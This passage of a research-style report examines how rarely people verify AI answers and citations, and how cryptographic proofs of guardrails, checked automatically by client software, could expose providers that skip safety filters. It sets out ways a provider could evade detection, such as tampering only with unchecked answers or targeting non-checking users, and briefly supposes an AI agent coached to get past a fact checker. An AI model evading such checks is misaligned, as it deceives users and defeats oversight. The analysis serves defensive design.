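About 95% of respondents were also at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was accurate. Warren and colleagues tested roughly this ability in a different group of people, and the results, described below, suggest that the confidence is misplaced.

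### What people do

The best field data come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). With their consent, Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary at the top of the page. Nearly all the summaries cited sources, usually three or more. Participants clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to these pages.

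Some of the other 99% had no reason to click, such as people who only wanted to know when a shop closes. People could also check a summary by clicking an ordinary search result, and they clicked one in another 8% of visits. (The figure was 15% without a summary, but summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, so they may not account for the whole difference.) Pew collected at most three links from each summary and had to repeat the searches some weeks later to find them, so it will have missed a few clicks. But some of the clicks it counted must have come from people who were curious and didn't doubt the summary. The true share of summaries that people checked against a cited source is probably still within a point or two of 1%.

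Unlike Google searchers, the 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) were asked to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. The instructions did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most systems still received satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, but even when told explicitly to judge accuracy, they mostly did so by reading the answer.

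Making sources easier to check helps less than one might hope. In a March 2024 experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*). Some saw answers with one or five numbered citations and could reveal a web address by moving the mouse over a number, which takes about a second. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), though 42% of these people did it at least once.

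A fourth study found much more checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it. Half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and only 54 on some.

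| Study | What counted as a check | Share of answers | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Saying that one verifies some of the time | Not measured | 94.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in an AI summary | 1% of visits | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% | 42% at least once |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% at best | Not reported |
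| Yazan and colleagues | Opening an ordinary web page | Not reported | 68% at least once, 41% every time |

Several features of the last experiment encouraged checking. Participants earned a small bonus for each question, the researchers had chosen questions that confuse chatbots, and everyone knew that the extension was recording them. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install it. The 41% is therefore better read as what willing people do when accuracy is the whole point of the task. It does show that the low figures elsewhere are not an upper limit on how much people will check.

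The links that the chatbot supplied with its answers made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages that people opened. People who doubted the chatbot went elsewhere for a second opinion, which is sensible because a dishonest or mistaken system may choose misleading sources. This matters for anyone designing a proof, because a badge under the answer also comes from the chatbot's developer, and people who doubt the chatbot may ignore it too.

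Yazan and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to consult web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether they checked depended mostly on habit. The strongest predictor measured was general trust in chatbots, and people who trusted them more were much less likely to look elsewhere. If people treated proofs the same way, the users who most needed a warning about a dishonest service would be the least likely to run the check.

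### What the signs do to belief

Confidence labels and source icons can affect people who never click on them. Warren and colleagues tested this in June 2025 on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some combination of sources and cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

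The choice of sign explained about 0.2% of the variation in how accurate people thought the answer was. None of the designs differed reliably from the plain answer or from one another on this measure. However, people who saw a confidence sign rated answers marked high-confidence as more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5).

This difference is small, but the difference between right and wrong answers was just as small, at 3.77 against 3.62. The label had the same effect whether or not the answer was correct, so a wrong answer with a high-confidence label would have seemed about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one. The errors were not subtle. One answer gave a starting dose for the blood pressure drug five times too high, and another advised watering a snake plant every day. These results cast doubt on the survey respondents'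 confidence in their own judgment.

Once the researchers revealed which answers were right, the choice of sign no longer significantly affected trust, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from under 0.1 standard deviations to nearly 2 standard deviations. Tausch and colleagues found much the same when they revealed how the investments had turned out. People pay attention to results when they have them. They can find out how a recipe turned out that evening, but they may not find out how a retirement fund did for 20 years, and until then a label is one of the few clues they have.

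These numbers warrant caution. Participants had nothing at stake, so they had no reason to study the label, and they saw only a single static picture, so they could not click on it. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot and an interest in how such labels perform. The finding that the labels barely work does not obviously serve that interest, but Meta staff helped choose which designs to test.

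Citations had a clearer effect in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Some participants unknowingly received random citations, taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these less than answers with relevant citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, which would mean that people respond partly to the mere presence of a source.

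That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. The direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations people had hovered over. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that chance could easily produce. So people who looked at an irrelevant source did not trust the answer more because of it. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

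People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They were not randomly assigned to check, so we can't conclude that checking lowered their trust. Someone who already finds an answer suspicious is more likely to look at its source. Ding and colleagues favor this explanation because they regard trust as a willingness to go without monitoring.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested signs meant to encourage doubt. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of AI answers about travel and sleep. Half of them also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a note recommending that they check with authoritative sources or a professional. This half expressed a stronger intention to verify than the other half (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale).

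Participants' actions are harder to interpret. Below the survey questions, both groups could expand a small item marked "source information", and 42% of the group with the safety signs did so, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the result was compatible with anything from no effect to a tripling of the odds. Opening the item took one tap and led to a short neutral panel, so even a real increase would show curiosity more than verification. People who saw the safety signs intended to check more, but the signs did not detectably reduce their willingness to follow the advice without checking.

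A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Labels warning of this tendency made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to return to it, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

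### When a badge takes the place of checking

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young Americans in depth, and the interviews suggest that the same badge might discourage some people from checking and help others check in the right place. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Others took it as the probability that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that matched its source, and several changed their interpretation partway through. Another used the label to decide how much research to do.

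No experiment has shown that a safety badge makes people check AI answers less. The case for expecting it is indirect: citations raised trust in one study, and trusting people checked less in another. Nor does it follow that every sign works this way, since the reminder in the Chinese trial pushed intentions in the opposite direction. It seems most likely to happen when

- the wording suggests that somebody has finished checking, as "verified" or "fact-checked" does
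- the person already trusts whoever appears to have issued the badge
- a real check would take effort and nothing in the answer looks wrong
- the person will not soon find out whether the answer was right.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a set of interviews about labels for AI systems, gives some support to the second condition. Interviewees' trust increased most when a responsible authority was behind the system and when they had experience of using it themselves. A developer could exploit this by making its badge look official, and a customer who had been satisfied for several months would already have the experience.

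All four conditions could hold for a "Guardrail attested" badge under financial advice. Whether that would be bad depends on which check the badge replaces. If an independent program has already tested the signature, the user loses nothing by not testing it again. But the user may also stop asking whether the advice is true, which the attestation does not cover. Browser users made a similar mistake when they took the padlock icon, which indicates a secure connection, as a sign that the website was honest.

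The size of the harm depends on the guardrail and the user. Suppose a user looks up 40% of a chatbot's claims and, generously, spots every false one among them. Loki, the fact checker in Jin and colleagues' tests, caught 81% of false items. If a badge for Loki persuaded this user to stop checking, they would still be better protected, because Loki would catch about twice as many false claims as they did. A user who used to look up everything would be worse off, since about a fifth of false claims would now get through. If the developer had coached its agent to get past Loki, both users would have given up their own checking without gaining any protection from Loki.

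The badge would do the most damage to careful people and to the customers of dishonest services. A working guardrail would still help the many people who check almost nothing, even if they misunderstood its badge. Human checking is also less effective in practice than in this example. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers, and the researchers suspect that people stopped as soon as one page agreed with the chatbot.

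### How a source link differs from a proof

Source links and cryptographic proofs both let readers check something, but they involve different work. To use a link, a person has to open the page, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it supports the answer and whether the page is reliable. Software can easily test whether the link opens, but the other steps need judgment.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The best four scored above 90%. More than 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer.

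Readers who check an answer by following its link can miss this kind of error. If a chatbot takes its answer from a page about a similar event, the link works, the page is genuine, and its content matches the answer. A reader who compares the two may feel more certain of a wrong answer. To catch the error, they would need to know that a better source exists. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and they scored only 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other regions. Readers of those answers would have had to notice that the sources were a poor choice for local news.

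A second AI system can do some of the checking. Yazan and colleagues found that people who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers, although they may have differed in other ways. But the second system can also be wrong, and it may have used the same misleading page as the first.

Testing an attestation requires no such judgment, so a program can do it for every answer, whereas users may check less often as they get bored or come to trust the chatbot. The click rates in this section are therefore highly relevant to a badge that users must click to verify, but have almost no bearing on a proof that software tests automatically.

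If the check depends on a click, people could well open proofs less often than they follow links. Following a link may at least teach them something about the subject they asked about, and Google users still did so in only 1% of visits. Opening a proof would show them a result about software. It would not help them make sure that the information was accurate, which was the most common reason people gave Warren and colleagues for checking.

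An exact test covers less. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed statements about requests to AI models and the models' answers, lists truthfulness among the things its signatures do not prove. It also notes that if the signer is dishonest, or the verifier trusts the wrong signer, a valid signature shows only that this signer signed. Someone still has to decide which signers and which guardrails to trust. That decision does not have to be repeated for every answer, as judging a source link does, and someone other than the reader can make it.

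## How many people must check for cheating to be found

Low check rates might not matter if a few careful users can protect everyone else. A provider that cheats thousands of people has to avoid detection by all of them, since a single user who tests a proof and publishes the result can alert the rest. Whether this works depends on how likely each victim is to notice the problem and on what happens after someone reports it.

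### The arithmetic of a few checkers

Suppose a provider sends k altered answers, each to a different user. An altered answer here means one that skipped the promised guardrail or that the provider changed afterward, so its proof is missing or fails. For each answer there is some probability p that the user checks the proof, recognizes the failure and reports it. If users act independently, the chance that nobody reports any of the k answers is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one report is

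1 − (1 − p)^k.

In an experiment with altered ballots, voters reported 6.6% of the alterations. If users reported altered AI answers at the same rate, the chance of at least one report would be about 50% for 10 altered answers and 99.9% for 100. But a provider that wants to defraud one wealthy customer needs to alter only one answer, and the chance of a report would then be 6.6%, however many other people use the service.

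If each altered answer has a probability p of being reported, the first report comes after 1/p altered answers on average. That is about 15 answers if p is 6.6%, but 5,000 if people report as rarely as they clicked on Chrome's padlock (0.02% of page loads). By then most of the victims have read their answers and perhaps bought the crypto token. A few careful users mainly protect the people who come later. They protect earlier users only if fear of being reported deters the provider from cheating.

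### What voters do with an altered ballot

Researchers have measured p in elections, but nobody has yet measured it for AI proofs. With a ballot marking device, the voter chooses candidates on a touch screen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that the voter feeds into a scanner. A hacked machine could print the wrong name, and officials recounting the paper ballots would not detect the change, because only the voter knows which name they chose.

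For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 people that the study was testing the usability of a new voting machine, and had them vote in 13 races from the city's latest midterm election. The machine changed one race on every printed ballot. Of the 91 people who received no reminder or other help, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error.

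That 6.6% comes from only six people. The true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 14%, so the chance of a report after 10 altered ballots would be from 22% to 78%. The election was also a mock one, so participants had less reason than real voters to care about a wrong name.

Bernhard and colleagues then tried several ways to raise the rate. Neither a sign above the scanner nor a reminder at check-in made a measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group did not notice the sign. When a poll worker spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, reporting rose to 14% on average. Combining the poll worker's reminder with a written list of candidates to vote for helped most. Among the 26 people who followed the list exactly, 73% caught the error. They had good reason to compare the ballot with the list because they were voting for assigned candidates, many of them probably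 unfamiliar. People voting for their own favorites might be less careful.

Other researchers have shown that checking a printed ballot for errors is easy. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) found that only 25 of 108 people examined their printout, but 19 of those 25 spotted at least one error. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, then told 64 people to find any differences between the ballot and their votes, and let them keep a list of candidates in hand. The participants judged 1,440 contests and made four mistakes.

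This accuracy figure slightly overstates how well people found errors, because most of the contests had none. The design implies that about 224 contests were altered, and people missed three of them, so they still caught an excellent share, nearly 99%. They took about a minute to check a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes to check one with 40.

These results fit together if we treat p as the product of the probabilities that a person looks, that they recognize the error, and that they report it. People recognize nearly every error when they look properly, but few look properly without a prompt. In Bernhard's groups without help, 36 people looked at the ballot but only six reported the error, so many of the others probably just glanced at it.

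Warning people about a specific threat can also help. In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), a study of voter registration for online elections, some participants used a kiosk rigged to misbehave. Only 10% of them reported the problem to the person running the study. In a second group, who had first watched a video that mentioned the small possibility of a compromised kiosk, 47% did. Each group had only about 30 people, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

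A similar warning might make AI users more alert for a while. But a voter has to stay alert for only a few minutes every year or two, while a chatbot user may receive 20 answers a day. Checking would also be harder if users had to handle the raw proofs. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) argues that if only 7% of voters properly check a printout already in their hands, even fewer will follow instructions for verifying a digital signature. A program that did the cryptography would remove most of this difficulty, but users would still have to notice the result and report it.

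### Checking real votes in Estonia

Estonia has figures from real elections. Its citizens can vote online, and since 2013 have been able to check their vote with a phone app. The voter scans a code on the computer screen, and the phone shows which candidate the vote on the election server is for. This is hard for malware on the computer to fake, because the phone is a separate device. The app does not show whether officials later count the vote correctly.

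Nearly 10% of internet voters used the vote-checking app in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate until then, according to *I-voting*, a page by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). At that rate, if malware altered 44 votes at random and everyone who checked reported what they saw, there would be a 99% chance of at least one report. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that more than 270,800 people voted online in the October 2025 local elections. At the 2024 rate, about 27,000 of them would have checked their votes.

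Estonia's 10% is far higher than the 1% of visits in which Google users clicked a source in an AI summary, and the people checking were ordinary citizens casting real votes. However, 10% is only the share who used the app, so p is somewhat lower. An AI service probably could not match Estonia's rate, because Estonians check one important thing in an election that the whole country is following, and the app shows them a candidate's name, which they can compare with their choice at a glance.

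| Rate used as p | Chance of a report after 10 altered answers | After 100 | Altered answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (clicks on Chrome's padlock) | 0.2% | 2% | about 15,000 |
| 1% (clicks on sources in Google's AI summaries) | 10% | 63% | about 300 |
| 6.6% (voters without a reminder) | 50% | 99.9% | 44 |
| 10% (Estonians who checked their vote) | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
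| 14% (voters with a spoken reminder) | 78% | over 99.9% | 20 |
| 73% (voters with a reminder and a list) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |

The rates for Chrome, Google and Estonia are too high to use as p, because they count everyone who looked, and some of those people would not recognize a problem or report it. Even so, most of these rates are high enough that someone would probably report a large service that cheated thousands of users at random. A report would be much less likely if the service cheated only ten people.

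### Why one report may not be enough

Cheating is found only if somebody takes reports of it seriously. When a voter says that a voting machine printed the wrong name, officials cannot tell whether the machine cheated, the voter pressed the wrong button, or the voter is lying to discredit the election. Bernhard and colleagues therefore assume that officials will act only when the number of complaints passes some threshold, and they calculate how many complaints a successful fraud would produce.

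Suppose the winner's margin is a share m of all votes. Switching one vote takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so an attacker has to switch m/2 of the ballots to change the result. If voters catch and correct a share d of the misprinted ballots, the attacker must misprint more of them, m/(2(1 − d)) in all. The share of all voters who complain is then

m × d / (2(1 − d)).

With a margin of 1% and 1,000 voters at each polling place, there would be an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place if voters correct 20% of the errors, and 20 if they correct 80%. Complaints rise faster than the correction rate because the attacker must misprint another ballot for each one a voter corrects.

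At the measured rate of 6.6% and a margin of 0.5%, only about 1 voter in 5,700 would complain, or about 177 in an election with a million voters. Under the detection formula, at least one report is practically certain, but with 1,000 voters per polling place, most polling places would receive no complaints. For 0.1% of voters to complain, which might justify an investigation, voters would have to catch 29% of the errors. For 1% to complain, which might justify something as drastic as a new election, they would have to catch 80%.

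If AI users sent their complaints to the provider, each user would see one failed proof and perhaps receive an apology about a software update, while only the provider could see that hundreds of other people had complained. A public forum, an app store or another independent body would have to collect the reports for anyone else to notice the pattern.

If it takes several reports to expose cheating, a provider can alter more answers before it is caught. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme that people can check without cryptography, notes that the public might easily dismiss a single claim of fraud, so it calculates the chance that at least ten voters catch the fraud independently. At p = 6.6%, a provider would have to alter about 240 answers for a 95% chance of ten reports, compared with 44 for one report. A service that cheats on a large scale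 would still reach that number quickly.

False reports are a bigger obstacle. In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, about 8% of the people who used an honest kiosk said in the exit survey that they had noticed something irregular, mostly because the process had confused them. With AI proofs, many false reports would come from harmless faults. Suppose, as in the earlier example about warnings, that a service sends a million answers a day, and 1,000 fail their checks because of faults and 10 because of tampering. If users reported 6.6% of all failures, they would send about 66 false reports a day and usually no more than one real one.

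Counting these reports would not reveal the tampering, because the daily total would vary by about 8 through chance alone. The provider would have to tamper with about 250 answers a day, instead of 10, to raise the total by twice that amount. Fewer faults would make tampering easier to detect, as would a record of which test failed.

### Reports that other people can confirm

Officials would not need a threshold if each report came with evidence that anyone could test. The report in the 2011 DigiNotar case came with such evidence, and the case is probably the best example of a single user exposing a serious attack.

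DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root key the major browsers trusted. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

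Most browsers accepted the certificate, but Chrome showed a warning because it had recently acquired a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites should use. In late August an Iranian Gmail user described the warning on a Google help forum and posted the certificate's details. DigiNotar's signature identified it as the issuer, and Google could confirm that it had never asked DigiNotar for a certificate. Within days the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

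This supports the argument that a few checkers can protect everyone, since one person's report ended the attack for all its victims. But the report came late. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, identified about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, that had encountered the false Google certificate, and many of those users' emails may already have been exposed. Other people may have seen the warning and clicked past it, or left without telling anyone. If the attacker had targeted 50 dissidents instead, perhaps nobody would have reported it.

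Chrome had also detected the false certificate for the user, so he only had to take the warning seriously and tell someone who could investigate. An AI user with a good verification program would be in much the same position. But Google had a strong interest in investigating an attack on its own customers, and a chatbot developer that was itself cheating would have no such interest.

How convincing a user's report of cheating would be depends on how the proof failed. If the trusted hardware signed a document with the wrong measurement, anyone can confirm that a different program ran, but not who ran it. A competitor could rent the same kind of hardware, run a wrapper with an empty guardrail, and claim that the document came from the ALICE chatbot. Users could show where an answer came from only if the developer also signed each answer with its own key.

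If the signature is invalid or the proof is missing, the user has even less evidence of cheating. Anyone can invalidate a proof by changing one character, or claim that no proof arrived, so the developer can blame the user, much as officials can suspect that a voter pressed the wrong button. A developer who wanted to cheat would therefore be safer sending no proof than sending one with the wrong measurement. The developer's signature would also help here. If the developer had promised a proof with every answer and signed each answer together with any proof that came with it, the user could show that the proof was missing or invalid.

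Other people could also ask the chatbot the same question and see whether their proofs fail. This would confirm a report that a service had switched off its guardrail for everybody, but it would not help if the service cheated only one person.

Victims may also blame themselves. In Bernhard's exit survey, five of the people who described an error thought they might have caused it, although the machine had altered every ballot. Three participants worried they would not know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election. An AI user who sees a mismatched hash has even more reason to suspect a copying mistake.

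### When the provider knows who checks

The detection formula assumes that the provider chooses its victims without knowing who will check. If it can avoid careful users, the chance of detection depends on the value of p among the users it targets, not the average across all users. Suppose users report 6.6% of altered answers on average, but the provider can target a group that reports only 0.5%. After 100 altered answers, the chance of at least one report falls from 99.9% to 39%.

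Voting machines have some information that could help them target voters who are less likely to notice errors. In Bernhard's experiment, 74% of the people who noticed the error had voted in every race, compared with 63% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but hacked machines could exploit any real pattern like this. They could also target voters who use large text or an audio ballot, who may find a printout harder to check. Bernhard and colleagues therefore think their model is too optimistic about catching a sophisticated attacker.

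A chatbot provider knows much more about its users, since it may have months of conversations with each of them and know what they do for a living. If users have to click a badge or ask the chatbot for a proof, the provider also has a record of who has ever done so. Yazan and colleagues found that checking web pages was largely a habit. If checking proofs is also a habit, a provider could soon learn which users it can cheat without being caught.

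Users' habits also mean that k in the formula must be the number of people who receive altered answers, not the number of altered answers. Suppose 10% of users report two-thirds of the altered answers they receive and the other 90% never report any, for an average close to 6.6%. If 100 altered answers went to 100 random users, somebody would almost certainly report one. If all 100 went to one random user, the chance of a report would be only about 10%, because 90% of users never report any. A chatbot that misled one person for months could therefore escape notice more easily than the formula would suggest if k were the number of answers.

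The best defense is to hide the checks from the provider. If every answer came with an offline proof like that of Jin and colleagues, a program on the user's device could check the proof without contacting the provider, which would then have no record of who checks. But in their chat demonstration, users request proofs from the provider, so it can see who suspects cheating.

### Committing before the check

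Even a provider that knows nothing about its users can cheat without being caught if it knows before answering which messages will be checked. If users have to request proofs in their messages, a dishonest provider could run the guardrail only on messages that contain a request. Every requested proof would then be valid, however many people checked.

The provider therefore has to commit itself before it knows whether anyone will check. The order of events is:

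1. The provider sends the answer together with a proof, or with a hash that fixes what the proof will have to show.
2. The user, or someone acting for the user, decides whether to check.
3. The provider has to produce any proof it still owes, and it can no longer change the answer or the record.

Proof-of-guardrail can attach a full proof to every answer because making one takes only about a tenth of a second. Some proofs take dozens of times as much computation as the answer itself, which is too much to do every time. A provider using these can send a commitment that takes little computation with every answer and make the full proof for only a few.

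*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The provider returns a hash of the model's intermediate results with each answer. An auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after the answer has arrived. The provider must then prove that the results it committed to are close enough to those of the advertised model. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answer, but the provider needs so few of them that its service slows by only about 1%.

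The number of checks required follows from a version of the detection formula. If the provider cheats on a share α of its answers, and each check of an altered answer catches the problem with probability q, then the number of random checks that leaves only a probability η of missing the cheating is

N = log η / log(1 − α × q).

Guo and colleagues take α = 10%, q = 1% and η = 5%, which gives about 3,000 checks. The number is the same whether the provider gives a million answers a day or a billion. They propose a daily audit of about 3,000 answers and, to allow for false alarms, would reject the provider only if at least four results were suspicious. This would catch a cheating provider at least 30% of the time on any one day, and almost certainly within a month.

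However, they assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of its answers. This is reasonable for a company that uses a cheaper model to save money, because cheating on only a few answers would save very little. It is much less reasonable for a company that skips its guardrail to mislead a few rich investors. An attestation check should catch every altered answer it examines (q = 100%), so 29 random checks would be enough if the provider cheated on 10% of answers. If it cheated on 1 in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 checks.

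If users checked 1% of the answers from a service that sent a million a day, they would make 300,000 checks in a month. At 0.02%, that would take about four years. Random checking is therefore good at catching routine cheating but not rare cheating, even when the provider can't predict which answers users will check.

The checks also have to be impossible to predict. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing companies that train AI models for customers, requires the company to seal its records before a public service publishes the random number that determines which ones the auditor examines. The company must be able to seal only one version of its records, because otherwise it could prepare several and submit whichever suited the random number. *VeriLLM* (2025), which checks AI answers produced on a network of independent computers, also chooses its samples after the computers have committed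 to their results, and it makes test requests look the same as real ones.

In a "cast-or-audit" voting system, the machine commits to an encrypted ballot before the voter chooses whether to cast it or open it for inspection, so the machine cannot predict which ballots voters will open. But *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023) cites usability studies in which voters tended not to verify their votes and had serious trouble understanding the idea. Estonia's app is simpler because voters check the same vote they cast. AI proofs could similarly let users check the answer they actually received.

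### Careful buyers and careless ones

Economists and lawyers have made a related argument about contracts, known as the informed-minority argument, which Schwartz and Wilde set out in 1979. Most buyers do not read the small print, but a seller who cannot tell which buyers do has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough buyers read the terms and reject bad ones, the seller will offer good terms to keep those buyers, and the buyers who never read the terms will benefit too.

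*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether such a minority exists among people who buy software. It tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read more than a small part. If everyone who opened the agreement refused to buy, a company would lose at most about 0.2% of its customers, so a bad term that raised its profits by more than that would still be worth including.

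If users open AI proofs as rarely as shoppers open license agreements, the threat of losing careful customers will not stop providers from cheating. A shopper who dislikes a license term usually just buys something else, and the seller loses one sale. But an AI user who publishes convincing evidence that a safety filter was off could drive away many of the provider's other customers. At p = 0.2%, there is a 95% chance of at least one report after about 1,500 altered answers, so even this tiny minority could expose large-scale cheating if its reports are convincing.

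However, a software company normally shows every buyer the same license, so one careful reader can tell everyone else what it contains. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, so one user's valid proof doesn't show whether anyone else's answers went through the guardrail.

The wrapper that contains the guardrail is more like the license, because it can be the same for every user. Only a few people need to read its code, since one expert who finds a serious flaw can warn everyone who relies on it, as long as they all have the same reference value (transparency logs can help ensure this). But the expert's work protects a particular user only if someone or something also checks that user's own proof.

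## Software that checks on the user's behalf

Web browsers check website certificates for their users. In the Chrome experiment on company names, people opened a website's certificate about twice in every 100,000 page loads, but Chrome checked the certificate on every encrypted connection. HTTPS therefore protects people who have never heard of certificates. An AI app could check safety proofs the same way, and Apple and WhatsApp already have software that automatically checks a closely related kind of proof.

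### How a browser tests a certificate

A browser checks a certificate's signature chain, name and dates, but passing those tests shows only that the certificate is genuine. Certificates are public, so an attacker could copy a bank's certificate and present it. The browser also makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key. At the start of each connection, the browser sends a new random number, and the server must sign a record of the exchange that includes it. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier connection because it would contain a different number.

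The false Google certificate in the DigiNotar case would have passed all of these tests, since a trusted authority had signed it. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes such certificates. Chrome and Safari have required it for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority sends a draft to several logs, which different organizations run.
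2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to add the draft to its public record, usually within a day.
3. The authority includes these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs that the browser maker recognizes.
5. Anyone can read the logs and look for certificates that a domain's owner never requested.

A log's operator cannot quietly delete an entry, because changing or deleting any entry would change a hash that the operator has signed and published. The log computes this hash by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one neighboring hash for each level, and the checker recomputes the final hash. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log with a billion entries has about 30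 levels, and the proof is less than a kilobyte.

Browsers usually accept a log's signed promise without asking for this proof, so someone else has to check that log operators are honest. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator could still show different histories to different readers (a "split view") or present an old history as the current one. To catch this, readers have to compare the histories they have seen, or independent witnesses have to keep track of the log.

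Domain owners, security companies, researchers and browser makers all watch the logs, mostly with programs that alert them when a certificate for a chosen name appears. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. But those watching sometimes miss unauthorized certificates. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 of them for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare offers customers alerts about new certificates, but it did not notice these until someone else pointed them out in September 2025. Few people were at risk, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina.

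### An AI client that does the same

An app, browser or operating system could test a guardrail proof for every answer, with no button for the user to click. For the proof-of-guardrail system, the client would have to

1. send a new random number n along with the user's message x
2. hold back the response r when it arrives, and collect the attestation document
3. test the signature and its chain, and make sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the key or declared the firmware unsafe
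4. compare the measurement with a reference value from a public log or an approved list, never from the chatbot's own message
5. hash x, n and the exact text it is about to display, and compare the result with the hash in the document
6. show the answer, refuse it or warn the user.

Including n in the hash makes the proof fresh, because nobody could have prepared a matching document before the client chose n. It also prevents a developer from reusing the answer to a harmless question. The client hashes the words that will appear on the screen, which avoids the problem in the chat demonstration, where users could pass the check by hashing a different copy of the response.

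Checking 20 answers a day at 5 milliseconds per proof would take software about 37 seconds of computing a year, while a person who spent 10 seconds on each would need 20 hours. The delay before each check is a bigger inconvenience than the computing time. Chatbots normally display answers word by word, but the hash covers the whole response, so the client cannot check it until the last word arrives. The client could make the user wait, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the check fails, by which time the user may have read it. If a fact checker takes 20 seconds to review the finished answer, the user has to wait anyway.

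The client can also test the connection instead of each answer. In attested TLS, the attestation is tied to the keys of an encrypted connection. The client checks the attestation once, and everything that then arrives over that connection comes from the measured program. This takes less work and lets the client display words as they arrive. But the user gets no signed document for a particular answer, so a user who was cheated would have little evidence to show anyone else. An app could test every connection and also collect signed proofs for answers about money.

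The client must then decide what caused a failure, which it can do better than a user can. If it doesn't recognize a measurement, it may only need to look for a newer entry in the log and try again. If half of the harmless faults in the earlier example disappeared on a second attempt, the fault rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The client should still record the first failure, because otherwise a service could try to cheat on every first attempt and comply on the second.

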